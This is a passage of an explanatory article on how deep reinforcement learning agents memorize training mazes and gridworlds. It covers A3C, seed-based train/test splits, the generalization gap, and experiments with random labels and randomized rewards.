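# Memorization of random mazes and gridworlds by deep reinforcement learning agents

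## Training and testing an agent on separate mazes

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. A program acts in a simulated world, receives rewards and penalties, and adjusts its network so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. In 2017 and 2018, several research groups trained such programs on a limited set of mazes or gridworlds (simulated worlds made of square cells) and then tested them on new ones. Programs with near-perfect training scores often failed on the new layouts, and some fitted rewards that the researchers had assigned at random. In what is usually called memorization, a program scores well on its training mazes by using information specific to them, which does not help in other mazes. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) reports the central maze experiments on this subject.

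### States, actions and returns

Suppose a maze has five by five cells and contains some walls, a gem, a bomb and an exit. The program that moves through it is the agent, and everything else is the environment. At each step the agent receives the current state (the positions of the walls, the objects and the agent itself) and chooses an action: up, down, left or right. The agent then receives a new state and a numerical reward from the environment. The reward is +1 for reaching the gem, −1 for reaching the bomb and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run from the starting cell until the agent reaches the exit or runs out of time, and the return is the total reward for the episode. An agent that takes the gem and leaves has a return of 1, or 0 if it also hits the bomb. Some mazes are partially observed, meaning the agent receives only part of the state, such as the cells around it.

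The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. For each state it gives every action a probability, perhaps 70 percent for "right" in one cell and 10 percent for each of the other three moves. A table of at most 100 rows could hold the whole policy for this maze, since there are at most 25 positions and four combinations of gem and bomb present or gone. But the table would be useless if the walls moved. A neural network computes the probabilities from a picture of the maze, so it can produce an answer for any maze of the right size, including one it has never processed, though that answer may be poor.

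A fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), connects each input to each unit in its first layer with a separate weight, so what it learns about a gem in one cell does not automatically carry over to a gem in another. A convolutional network (ConvNet) applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can detect a pattern in one corner after learning it in another.

### How the network improves

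The maze experiments used asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), a training method that Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its network outputs a policy, called the actor, and an estimate of the current state's value, called the critic. The value is the return the agent can still expect from that state. At the start of training, both outputs are close to arbitrary, so the agent wanders.

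The agent acts for a short stretch of steps, and the method then compares what happened with what the critic had estimated. For an action followed by k rewards before the stretch ends, the comparison is

A = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the critic's value for the state in which the agent took the action, V(s′) its value for the state at the end of the stretch, and γ a discount factor, at most 1, which makes late rewards count for less than early ones. The result A estimates the advantage of the action: how much better things went than the critic's estimate. Say γ is 0.9 and the critic valued the agent's cell at 0.4. The agent steps right, then right again onto the gem, so the rewards are 0 and 1. With the gem gone only the exit remains, and the critic values that situation at 0. The advantage of the first step is then 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

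A3C changes the network's weights in proportion to A · ∇ log π(a | s), where A is the advantage and the gradient is the direction of weight change that most quickly raises the log-probability of the chosen action a in state s. A positive advantage therefore makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. A separate update moves the critic's estimate from 0.4 towards 0.9. Mnih and colleagues also added a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions, because it discouraged the network from settling on one action too early. "Asynchronous" refers to the several workers, each in its own copy of the environment, that update one shared set of weights. Learning is steadier because the workers are in different situations at any given moment.

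All the information in these updates comes from the mazes the workers ran in, so it matters a good deal which mazes those are.

### Seeds as a training set

A program generates thousands of mazes, using pseudorandom numbers to place the walls and objects. One starting number, the seed, determines the whole sequence of pseudorandom numbers, so the same seed always produces the same maze. Different seeds almost always produce different mazes. Each fixed arrangement of walls and objects is called a level and is identified by its seed.

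Mnih and colleagues had already trained an A3C agent in a three-dimensional environment called Labyrinth, with a new random maze generated for every episode. The agent averaged about 50 points in one-minute episodes, in which an apple was worth 1 point and a portal 10, and the researchers concluded that it had learned a reasonable strategy for exploring mazes in general. Because every episode used a new maze, the agent could gain little from memorizing layouts, and its training score already measured its performance on new mazes.

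If the generator draws from a finite pool of only ten seeds, each level recurs many times over a long training run, just as labelled pictures do when training a picture classifier. The ten levels then serve as a training set, and other seeds can supply a test set. Zhang and colleagues took the idea of a finite pool from video games, which ship with a limited number of levels. They used separate pools of seeds for training and testing, and added a test worker to A3C. This worker copies the latest weights, plays the test levels and reports its returns, but computes no updates, so the network learns nothing from the test levels.

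Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, gave a more general reason for splitting by seed. They pointed out that a simulator is a deterministic program whose only randomness comes from the seed. An agent trained long enough on a fixed set of seeds will exhaust that randomness, so the only way to separate training from testing within one simulator is to use different seeds for each.

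Giving training and test levels different seeds does not guarantee that the levels differ, because different seeds can produce the same level, especially when the levels are small. A careful experimenter therefore compares the levels themselves as well as the seed numbers.

### The generalization gap

Let there be N training levels and M test levels, and let G(π, i) be the average return of the policy π on level i. The generalization gap is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the test levels:

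Gap(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ G(π, trainᵢ) − (1/M) Σⱼ G(π, testⱼ)

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau defined the gap in essentially this form and used 100 test seeds throughout. The returns here are undiscounted totals. An agent that averages 0.95 on ten training mazes and 0.15 on a hundred test mazes has a gap of 0.8. A positive gap means the agent does worse on new levels.

However, a small gap does not show that an agent is skilled. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note that a random policy is likely to have a gap of about zero because it performs equally badly everywhere. They recommend using the gap only as a supplement to the test return.

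*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) also compared trained agents with random play on the same levels of ProcGen, a suite of games with seeded levels. In the game heist, agents trained for 8 million steps had an average return of 2.88 on new levels, compared with 3.15 for random play, a difference within the noise. Extending training to 25 million steps raised the agents' return on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but did not change their return on new levels.

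The same work showed that test scores can depend on how agents choose their actions. An experimenter can draw each action from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In the game miner, agents averaged 5.93 on new levels under the first rule and 0.60 under the second, with random play at 1.17. The weights were identical in both cases. Two published gaps between training and test scores are therefore hard to compare unless both were measured under the same rule.

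### Why the split was unusual

Supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, had long kept its test data separate from its training data, but reinforcement learning mostly had not. Atari games were the leading benchmark, and Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) described how researchers scored agents on them in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. Nearly every game began in the same state and responded identically to identical actions, so a program could do well by replaying a memorized sequence of moves. Some groups froze the agent after training and then scored it, but on the game it had trained on. Machado and colleagues recommended dropping the separate evaluation phase and reporting the average score over the last episodes of training, because in the traditional view an agent should keep improving as it acts, with no point at which training ends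 and testing begins. They did favour using some games to choose an algorithm's settings and others to judge it, but the agent would still train on each game in which it was judged.

As late as December 2018, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues wrote in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that it was customary to train and test agents in the same environments. They suspected that this was also why researchers in the field seldom used the standard remedies for overfitting, which means fitting the training data in ways that do not carry over to new data. When the training and test levels are the same, there is no gap in performance to reduce, so the remedies appear to do nothing.

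In 2011, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues had already argued, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, for evaluating on many environments drawn from a probability distribution. They worried more about overfitting by the designer than by the trained policy. Someone who tunes an algorithm on a single benchmark learns a great deal about that benchmark, and in the extreme case can build in the optimal solution and beat every program that really learns. They proposed that the designer tune on some sampled environments and the evaluator test on others. In a demonstration, they chose each algorithm's settings on 25 environments and then ran it on 100 more, where it learned from scratch in each one.

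Whiteson and colleagues thought that overfitting was typically not a concern in reinforcement learning, because a simulator can always produce fresh data. The 2018 experiments removed this safeguard by limiting training to a fixed set of levels, and tested the finished policy without further learning.

*Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), a benchmark released in the same month as the maze study, also kept separate levels for training and testing, although it allowed an agent a million steps of practice at test time. It used the *Sonic the Hedgehog* video games, whose levels within one zone tend to share textures and objects but differ in layout. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced ProcGen, agents struggled to generalize from the few training levels available and progress was hard to measure. Generated levels remove that shortage,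 and testing on separate levels has since become normal practice, at least for ProcGen. Of twelve published codebases that Keshari audited, eleven test on levels kept out of training.

### New levels and new kinds of level

A test maze can be new only in its layout, or it can also differ in size or contents. If the five-by-five generator makes the training levels from seeds 1 to 10 and the test levels from seeds 1001 to 1100, the layouts differ but the size, objects and rewards follow the same rules. Testing the agent in nine-by-nine mazes, or in mazes with two bombs, would be a systematic change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLiD*, ran both kinds of test on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained on six-by-six boards with one box, then tested on 512 other seeds for boards of the same kind and another 512 for eight-by-eight boards with two boxes.

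Zhang, Ballas and Pineau call generalization "within-task" when the simulator's settings stay the same and "out-of-task" when they change. The difference affects how far a bad test score reflects a fault in the agent. Training in mazes with one bomb may contain no information about what to do with two, and Kirk and colleagues observe that it is easy to construct cases in which no agent could generalize without extra knowledge about the new levels. When the test levels come from the same generator with a fresh seed, missing information is a much less likely explanation for failure. The training levels are then a fair sample of what the agent will meet, if sometimes a very small one, and a policy that solves all of them but fails on the next has learned something too specific to them.

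## Perfect training scores and failure on new mazes

Zhang and colleagues published their maze study in April 2018. In its basic experiment, each kind of object had the same reward value in every level (a companion experiment reversed some rewards at random). On the easiest maze, the selected agents reached the highest possible return on their training levels, whether they trained on ten levels or ten thousand. Their returns on new levels ranged from below zero to perfect.

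### The mazes and their rewards

There were three kinds of maze. BASIC is an empty room of 9 by 9 cells. BLOCKS is 13 by 13 and has eight single-cell obstacles in random places. TUNNEL is also 13 by 13, and its random continuous walls form corridors, some of them long, which make it the hardest of the three to navigate. The generator makes every level solvable by ensuring at least one route to everything worth collecting.

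Each level contains five objects. The agent receives +1 for a red diamond or a blue diamond, −1 for a bomb or a thunderbolt, and +0.1 for a key, which ends the episode. If the agent has not taken the key within 200 steps, it loses 1 point and the episode ends. Moving has no penalty, but the agent loses 0.01 each time it tries to walk into a wall or an obstacle.

The best possible return is therefore 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1. To earn it, the agent must collect both diamonds before the key, avoid the bomb and the thunderbolt, and never bump into a wall. An agent that goes straight for the key finishes with only 0.1, because collecting the key ends the episode.

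The agent can move in four directions or stay put. Its input is a picture of the whole maze, with separate layers for the walls, each object and the agent's position. When it fails on a new level, the cause is therefore not missing information about where things are.

### Scoring an episode

Zhang and colleagues followed one agent, trained on ten TUNNEL levels, step by step through several episodes. In one of its training levels, the agent collected both diamonds in about 24 steps, for a return of 2.0. It then wandered for about 27 more steps before taking the key, which raised the return to 2.1. The detour didn't lower the return because moving carries no penalty. In a second episode on the same level, the agent took a similar but not identical route because it samples its actions from a probability distribution. It bumped into a wall once, so its return was 1.99 before it took the key.

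The same agent did badly on a test level. It started in the top left corner, took a nearby diamond within the first few steps, and then stayed around that corner until time ran out. Just before the end its running total was 0.52, so it had tried to walk into a wall 48 times. With the penalty for running out of time, the return comes to

1.00 − 48 × 0.01 − 1.00 = −0.48

Zhang and colleagues hand-picked these levels as typical cases. The episodes illustrate how an agent can fail, but the evidence comes from the averages over many levels.

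### Training and test workers

The researchers trained the agents with A3C, using four training workers and one test worker. Whenever an episode ended, the worker started a new one on a random level from its own pool. The training pool held 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. Over the same length of training, an agent with 10 levels therefore saw each level 1,000 times as often as an agent with 10,000.

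The training workers updated the shared network after stretches of up to 15 steps. The test worker never updated the network, but it sampled actions from the policy's probabilities as the training workers did, so training and test returns are comparable in this respect.

The network keeps changing while a test worker plays, so an average over the worker's recent episodes mixes several versions of the policy rather than measuring a single one. Keshari found that six of the eleven ProcGen codebases with separate test levels produce their test scores this way during training, but did not measure how much difference it makes. In the mazes it probably makes little difference once the returns have levelled off.

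Zhang and colleagues did 20 separate training runs for each setting, such as one kind of maze with one number of training levels. Each run drew one of five ConvNets at random, the smallest with two layers of 11 filters and the largest with five layers of 64. It also drew a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.05, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The strength of the entropy bonus varied between 0.0001 and 0.05. Zhang and colleagues ranked the 20 runs by their return on the training levels and reported the average of the best five in the learning curves and of the best three in the table of final scores.

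### From ten levels to ten thousand

The final scores for the ConvNet agents on BASIC were as follows. Each return is an average over the best three runs.

| Training levels | Return on training levels | Return on test levels | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

The training return is the same in every row, so a researcher who looked only at training returns would have rated the four sets of agents equally good. MLP agents followed the same pattern, with somewhat lower test returns.

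Agents trained on ten levels averaged −0.1 on new levels. Walking straight to the key and ignoring the diamonds would have earned them 0.1, as long as they avoided the bomb and the thunderbolt. Finding such a path takes very little skill in BASIC because it has no inner walls.

It is less clear whether these agents did better than random play. Zhang and colleagues expected an untrained agent to have a negative return, because it often runs out of time, but they did not report a measured score for one. A rough comparison is possible all the same. If the generator places all the objects in the same random way, a randomly moving agent is as likely to step on the bomb or the thunderbolt as on a diamond, and these rewards cancel out on average. Let q be the probability that it finds the key in time and b the average number of times it walks into a wall. Its expected return is then

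0.1q − (1 − q) − 0.01b = 1.1q − 1 − 0.01b

Even with no penalties for walls, q would have to be about 0.82 for this to reach −0.1. A random walk is unlikely to find one particular cell of the room that often within 200 steps, so the ten-level agents had probably learned a little that helped on new levels.

Ten levels contain enough information to learn what the objects are worth, since all five objects appear in every level. But the objects' positions vary too little. The key, for example, starts in at most ten different cells throughout training. An agent can earn a perfect training return either by learning which way to walk in those ten levels or by learning to locate the key and head towards it. Only the second policy works when the key is somewhere else.

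Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 1.2 on new levels, a little more than half of the best possible return. They could have averaged this by solving many levels and failing badly on others, or by usually missing one diamond. Agents trained on 1,000 levels averaged only 0.1 below the best possible return, equivalent to missing one diamond in every ten levels.

At 10,000 levels, both returns rounded to 2.1. Since no agent can average more than 2.1, they differed by at most 0.05. With enough levels, the agents learned a general policy using the same kind of networks and training method as before. Neither the networks nor the method had therefore prevented agents from learning one.

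Copies of training levels among the test levels cannot explain the agents' perfect test return, even in so small a room. If the outer ring of cells is wall, seven by seven cells are free, and there are about ten billion ways to place the agent and five different objects in them. If the generator uses these placements about equally often, a given test level has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of matching at least one of 10,000 training levels.

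### Harder mazes and longer training

Zhang and colleagues plotted the results for BLOCKS and TUNNEL as curves and bars, without a table of scores. They stressed that the number of levels an agent needs depends heavily on the maze. In TUNNEL, agents needed more than 1,000 training levels before their test returns approached their training returns. An agent in TUNNEL must locate objects and find its way around walls that differ in every level.

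Their table suggests that BASIC takes closer to 1,000 levels than the 100 they reported. They wrote that 100 levels were enough to bring test returns close to returns on training levels with some added randomness. But the agents trained on 100 levels averaged 1.2 on new levels and 2.1 on unaltered training levels, which is the more direct comparison.

Neither number necessarily applies to other mazes. Cobbe and colleagues later used mazes of varying size, up to 25 by 25 cells, where the agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch around it. They still measured a sizeable gap between training and test performance after training on 20,000 levels.

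The test worker produces a learning curve alongside the one for the training levels, so the study could also track the gap between them during training. The gap started near zero, as it does for any random policy, and grew as the agents learned to solve their training levels, reaching 2.2 by the end of training on ten BASIC levels.

In supervised learning, a network's test score sometimes gets worse when training goes on too long, so researchers often stop early. Zhang and colleagues rarely saw this over-training in the mazes. Stopping early doesn't help if the test return levels off at a low value without ever having been higher.

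Results can differ on other tasks. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control simulated robots and tested them with added noise or altered physics. On a walking task, training and test performance improved together at first, but test performance declined as training continued. These tests changed the conditions, whereas the maze tests used new levels from the same generator, which may account for some of the difference.

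### Choosing the best runs

All the scores in the table come from the best three of 20 runs. Zhang and colleagues selected runs because training sometimes fails completely when the network's initial weights are unlucky. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) had discussed this problem. However, the maze runs also differed in their networks, learning rates and entropy bonuses. The highest learning rate was 5,000 times the lowest, and some of the values were probably unsuitable. Selecting the best runs therefore removed poor hyperparameters as well as unlucky initial weights, which amounted to a small hyperparameter search.

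Mnih and colleagues had done something similar in the original A3C paper, where they averaged the best five of 50 runs with different learning rates for some of their Atari results. Henderson and colleagues cited that paper when they warned that reporting only the top runs can mislead. They trained ten agents on a simulated running task with identical settings, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the initial weights and is unrelated to the seed of a maze. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although only the random seeds differed between the groups. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also refers to arguments that top runs are inadequate for comparing algorithms fairly.

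An average over the best three runs is a poor measure of how reliable the training is. If each run had only a one-in-four chance of success, at least three out of 20 would still succeed about 90% of the time, and the reported average would be perfect. The training return of 2.1 in every row shows that at least some runs solved their training levels, but not that a typical run did.

Selection can also make a score too high, because the best of many noisy results is usually due partly to luck. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of how much the scores of Atari agents vary, describes this bias in choosing the best-scoring model. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured a related bias in choosing hyperparameters. It estimated the true performance of each setting from 250 runs, then examined the effect of choosing among settings after only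 a few runs of each. With ten runs or fewer, tuning separately for each environment overstated performance several times as much as choosing one setting for a whole group of environments. The maze study ran each combination of network, learning rate and entropy bonus only once.

This bias is probably small for the training returns in the mazes. The maximum return is 2.1, and an agent cannot average that over many episodes by luck, so the selected agents had solved their training levels. The test returns were not used to choose the best runs, so the selection did not directly inflate them.

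The selection could still have affected the test returns indirectly, if runs with high training returns tend to do better or worse on new levels. Zhao and colleagues compared seven variants of one algorithm on five robot tasks with four kinds of changed conditions, and found a negative correlation between training return and test performance in 18 of the 20 combinations. Seven variants are few for a correlation, and the tests did not use new levels like those in the maze experiments. But smaller networks and an entropy bonus often improved test performance, and the maze runs differed in both network size and the strength of the entropy bonus. One of the 17 discarded runs with ten levels may therefore have generalized better than the three that Zhang and colleagues reported.

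The rows of the table may differ in more than the number of levels, because the best three runs with ten levels may have used different networks and learning rates from the best three with 10,000. Selecting runs by training return may also make the contrast between the first and last rows larger than it would be for typical runs. With ten levels, many runs may have come close to 2.1, and a few bumps into walls could have determined which ones counted as the best. With 10,000 levels, a high training return is harder to achieve by memorizing each level, so the ranking is more likely to favour agents with a general policy.

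This is unlikely to account for most of the contrast. The gap fell at every step, from 2.2 to almost nothing. But each setting had only three runs, and the table doesn't show how much they varied. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers even five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases.

The evidence most strongly supports the claim that an agent can solve all its training levels and still fail on new ones. A few clear examples are enough to establish this. Selecting runs with high training returns made sense for this purpose, because an agent that never learned its training levels could not show that success on them fails to carry over. The evidence is much weaker on how often such failures occur and on exactly how many training levels prevent them.

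In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) recommend choosing settings with one set of random seeds and measuring results with another. In the maze study, this would have meant retraining agents with the best settings from new initial weights and reporting every new run. A third pool of levels, used only to choose among the runs, would also have shown whether any of the 20 agents trained on ten levels had learned a policy that worked on other levels.

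## Agents that fit random rewards

In the basic maze experiment, a diamond was worth the same in every level, so an agent could learn one rule for all of them. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on mazes in which they had reversed some of the rewards at random. An agent can score well on these mazes only by memorizing what the objects are worth in each one, so its training return indicates how much it can memorize. The researchers adapted this test from an earlier experiment with image classifiers.

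### Random labels

In the earlier experiment, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on images with randomly assigned labels (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*). Three of the five authors later worked on the maze study. Their main data set was CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They trained each network once on the true labels and once on random ones, with the same settings.

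A picture of a frog might carry the label "truck", and it carried that label every time the network came to it. Nothing in the picture predicts such a label, so the network has to store it. These are the results without any of the usual remedies for overfitting:

| Network | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
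|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (a ConvNet) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (a ConvNet) | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but on new images they did no better than guessing among ten classes. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

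These results were a problem for theories that explained good generalization by the limited flexibility of a network. One standard measure of flexibility is Rademacher complexity,

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs, each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by coin toss, and h is any function the network can compute, with outputs between −1 and 1. R is the average agreement between random signs and the function that matches them best. For a network that can match almost any signs, R is close to its maximum of 1, and the theory then gives no useful limit on the gap between training and test error. Yet the same networks generalized well with true labels.

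Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. Their CIFAR10 images had 28 by 28 pixels in three colours after cropping, so about 102,000 weights would be enough to fit any labelling of all 50,000 images, and the small Inception network had about 1.65 million.

Regularization, which discourages overfitting, did not explain the good test scores either. On ImageNet, a network trained with dropout, which switches off random units, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. With true labels, networks generalized reasonably well even without regularization. The researchers concluded that regularization can improve test accuracy but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization.

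### Patterns before noise

A network that can store 50,000 arbitrary labels may not do so when the pictures predict the labels. To investigate this, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) used the behaviour of networks trained on noise as a working definition of memorization, then looked for the same behaviour in networks trained on real data.

In one experiment, an MLP was trained for a single pass through the data from each of 100 starting points. With real data, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, as one would expect if some examples fit a simple pattern. With noise, the examples differed much less in difficulty. The time needed to fit the data also grew much faster with the number of examples for noise than for real data, because examples of a real pattern are partly redundant, while each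 random label has to be stored separately.

They also randomized between 20% and 80% of the training labels and left the rest correct. The network learned the general pattern first, so its accuracy on validation images peaked before it had fitted the training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels.

Arpit and colleagues found that dropout could make it harder for networks to fit random labels, with little loss of accuracy on real data. They therefore gave regularization a larger role than Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had, at least in controlling how fast a network memorizes. They agreed that networks can fit noise, but concluded that networks learn real data differently, and that the amount of memorization depends on the data as well as the network and training method.

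### Reversed rewards in a maze

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with agents because networks in reinforcement learning tend to be smaller than image classifiers, and an agent passes through far more states than there are levels. The networks might have been too small, relative to this experience, for memorization to be a serious problem.

The maze version uses random signs in place of random labels. For each training level, the generator reverses the sign of each object's reward with probability p, independently of the other objects. The level's seed determines the outcome, so a level always has the same rewards. The generator then rescales the rewards so that the best possible return is again 2.1. If every object has a negative reward, it discards the assignment and draws a new one. Test levels keep the ordinary rewards. The agent's picture shows where each object is but not its reward,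 so the agent has to recognize the level.

Suppose that in one level the red diamond keeps its reward of +1, the blue diamond changes to −1, and the bomb and the thunderbolt both change to +1. With the key at +0.1, an agent could now collect 3.1. The simplest way to restore the maximum of 2.1 is to multiply all five rewards by 2.1/3.1, or about 0.68. The red diamond, the bomb and the thunderbolt are then worth 0.68 each, the blue diamond −0.68 and the key 0.07. An agent that follows the ordinary rule, taking both diamonds and then the key, ends up with

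0.68 − 0.68 + 0.07 = 0.07

It is not quite clear whether the key's reward can also change sign. Zhang and colleagues write that each object can flip and count the key among the five objects, but they never mention a key with a negative reward. The rule for discarding levels suggests that the key can flip, because no level would have only negative rewards if the key always kept its +0.1. In the one random-reward level they describe in detail, the bomb and the thunderbolt were worth exactly +1 and the diamonds −1. These values add up to a maximum of 2.1 without rescaling only if the key kept its +0.1, but it could still flip in other levels. Whether it can flip makes little difference to what the agent should do, since losing about 0.1 by taking the key is better than losing 1 by running out of time.

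### Storing thousands of signs

Each final return below for ConvNet agents in BASIC, the empty room, is an average over the three runs with the highest training returns, as in the basic experiment.

| Training levels | p = 0.2: training | p = 0.2: test | p = 0.4: training | p = 0.4: test | p = 0.5: training | p = 0.5: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 2.1 | −0.8 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
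| 100 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

At p = 0.5, every sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. For an agent that knew nothing about the individual levels, the best strategy on average would be to walk straight to the key, for a return of about 0.1. Even the lowest training return in that column, 1.2, therefore required a lot of information about particular levels.

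Apart from the key, each level contains four random signs, so 1,000 levels contain 4,000. Agents trained on 1,000 levels came within 0.1 of the best possible return, so they must have stored most of these signs. This is modest by the standards of image classification. A random choice among ten classes carries as much information as about 3.3 random signs, so the CIFAR10 networks stored the equivalent of about 166,000 signs.

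Zhang and colleagues attributed the drop at 10,000 levels to the limited capacity of the networks. Larger ConvNets reached 1.6 at p = 0.5, which supports this. However, an agent trained on 10,000 levels played each level a tenth as often as an agent trained on 1,000. Arpit and colleagues found that noise takes longer to fit as the number of examples grows, and that larger networks need fewer training steps to fit it. Some of the drop may therefore come from too little practice on each level. The agents had even more trouble in TUNNEL, the maze with corridors, but those trained on 10,000 levels still fitted part of the random rewards.

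The test returns at p = 0.5 had to be poor, because the training levels contained no information about what objects are worth in the test levels. They still improved from −0.6 with ten training levels to −0.1 with 1,000. An agent that navigates well but takes good and bad objects equally often would earn about 0.1 on the test levels if it reached the key in time. The agents trained on 1,000 levels came close to this, so they had probably learned to navigate, while those trained on ten must often have run out of time.

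One recorded episode, also hand-picked by Zhang and colleagues, supports this reading. They took an agent trained on 1,000 levels with purely random rewards and placed it at a random position in one of those levels. The bomb and the thunderbolt were each worth +1 in that level, and the agent collected both within about 31 steps while avoiding the two diamonds. It had memorized what the objects were worth, but it did not depend on a memorized route to reach them.

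### When most rewards keep their sign

At p = 0.2, the training levels still contain the general rule that diamonds are good and bombs are bad, but it holds in only about 80% of cases. As the number of training levels rose from ten to 10,000, the training return fell from 2.1 to 1.6 and the test return rose from −0.3 to 1.5.

Both changes probably have the same cause. Ten levels contain about eight reversed signs, which the network can easily store along with everything else about those levels. With 10,000 levels, there are about 8,000 reversed signs. The general rule is correct for the other 32,000 and takes up much less of the network's capacity than storing each sign separately. Relying on the rule lowers the agent's training return, because the rule fails at the reversed signs, but raises its test return, because the test levels have none.

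The agents still memorized to some extent. On the training levels, a policy that always takes both diamonds, avoids the other two objects and finishes with the key would earn an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per diamond, or 1.3 in total with the key. Rescaling lowers this total to about 1.2, assuming the key keeps its sign and leaving out levels where everything else is negative. The agents with 10,000 levels averaged 1.6, so they must have memorized some of the exceptions.

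When the training levels contain random exceptions and the test levels do not, an agent can memorize a good deal and still have a generalization gap near zero. With 10,000 levels the gap was only 0.1, which would suggest very little memorization in ordinary mazes. Here, however, a policy that follows the rule and memorizes nothing would average 1.2 on the training levels and 2.1 on the test levels, for a gap of −0.9.

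Unlike the maze agents trained on 10,000 levels, the CIFAR10 networks fitted their training set perfectly whatever fraction of the labels was random. Those agents are more like the networks that Arpit and colleagues observed partway through training, which had learned the pattern but not yet the exceptions. Longer training might have raised the agents' training return further and lowered their test return, but it is hard to tell because Zhang and colleagues reported only final returns for the random-reward mazes.

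### Random rewards for simulated machines

In June 2018 Zhang, Ballas and Pineau published a similar test on simulated machines, whose states are continuous quantities such as angles and speeds. They wrote that the random-label test does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, and they randomized the reward function instead. In Cartpole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and ordinarily earns 1 for every step until the pole falls. They divided the range of the pole's angle into three bins. With probability p, each bin received a random multiplier between −1 and 1 for every reward the agent earned there. Each seed had its own fixed multipliers.

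For example, if the multipliers for one seed are −0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, the agent loses 0.4 for each step with the pole in the first bin and gains 0.9 for each step in the second. An agent trained on one seed has at most three multipliers to learn, and an agent trained on 100 seeds has at most 300.

Agents trained with one seed learned the random rewards, most visibly when p was 0.5 or 1. Agents trained with 100 seeds learned the original task instead of memorizing the random rewards, except at p = 1, where their performance collapsed. The pattern was similar in Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball at a goal, although the results with one seed varied widely between runs.

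Zhang, Ballas and Pineau attributed the failure with 100 seeds to a lack of capacity. This is doubtful for Cartpole, since 300 multipliers are few compared with the 4,000 signs that the maze agents stored, even allowing for the different networks and training methods. More likely, the agent could not tell the seeds apart. The positions of the objects in a maze identify the level, but in Cartpole the agent receives only the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and runs from different seeds soon pass through much the same values. The same input then comes with different rewards, which no network can predict, however large.

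An agent in this situation can learn only the average reward over all seeds. A multiplier is absent with probability 1 − p and otherwise averages 0, so the average reward per step is

(1 − p) · 1 + p · 0 = 1 − p

This has the same sign as the original reward for any p below 1 and is zero at p = 1, where performance collapsed. The explanation fits Thrower less well, because the goal's position differs between seeds, so the agent could use it to identify the seed.

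The researchers caution that a good test score in Cartpole does not show that an agent ignored the random rewards. They trained the agents on the random rewards but tested them on the original reward. Any policy that finds some positive reward and keeps the pole up to collect more of it will also do well on the original task. In the mazes, however, an agent that learns the wrong sign for an object loses points on the test levels.

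Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also ran a test closer to the original random-label experiment. The agent moved a small window over a hidden image of a handwritten digit, uncovering it piece by piece, and earned a reward of 1 for naming the right class. Agents still achieved perfect training scores when 10,000 training images had random labels, though this required a larger network. They failed on new images. The agents could memorize all 10,000 labels because each image determined its label.

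### Differences between rewards and labels

The random-reward test in the mazes has the same main steps as the random-label test. In both, researchers fix arbitrary values, train the network on them repeatedly, and check whether it can fit them with the same training method that works on ordinary data. But a reward is a different kind of information from a label, which affects what the results mean.

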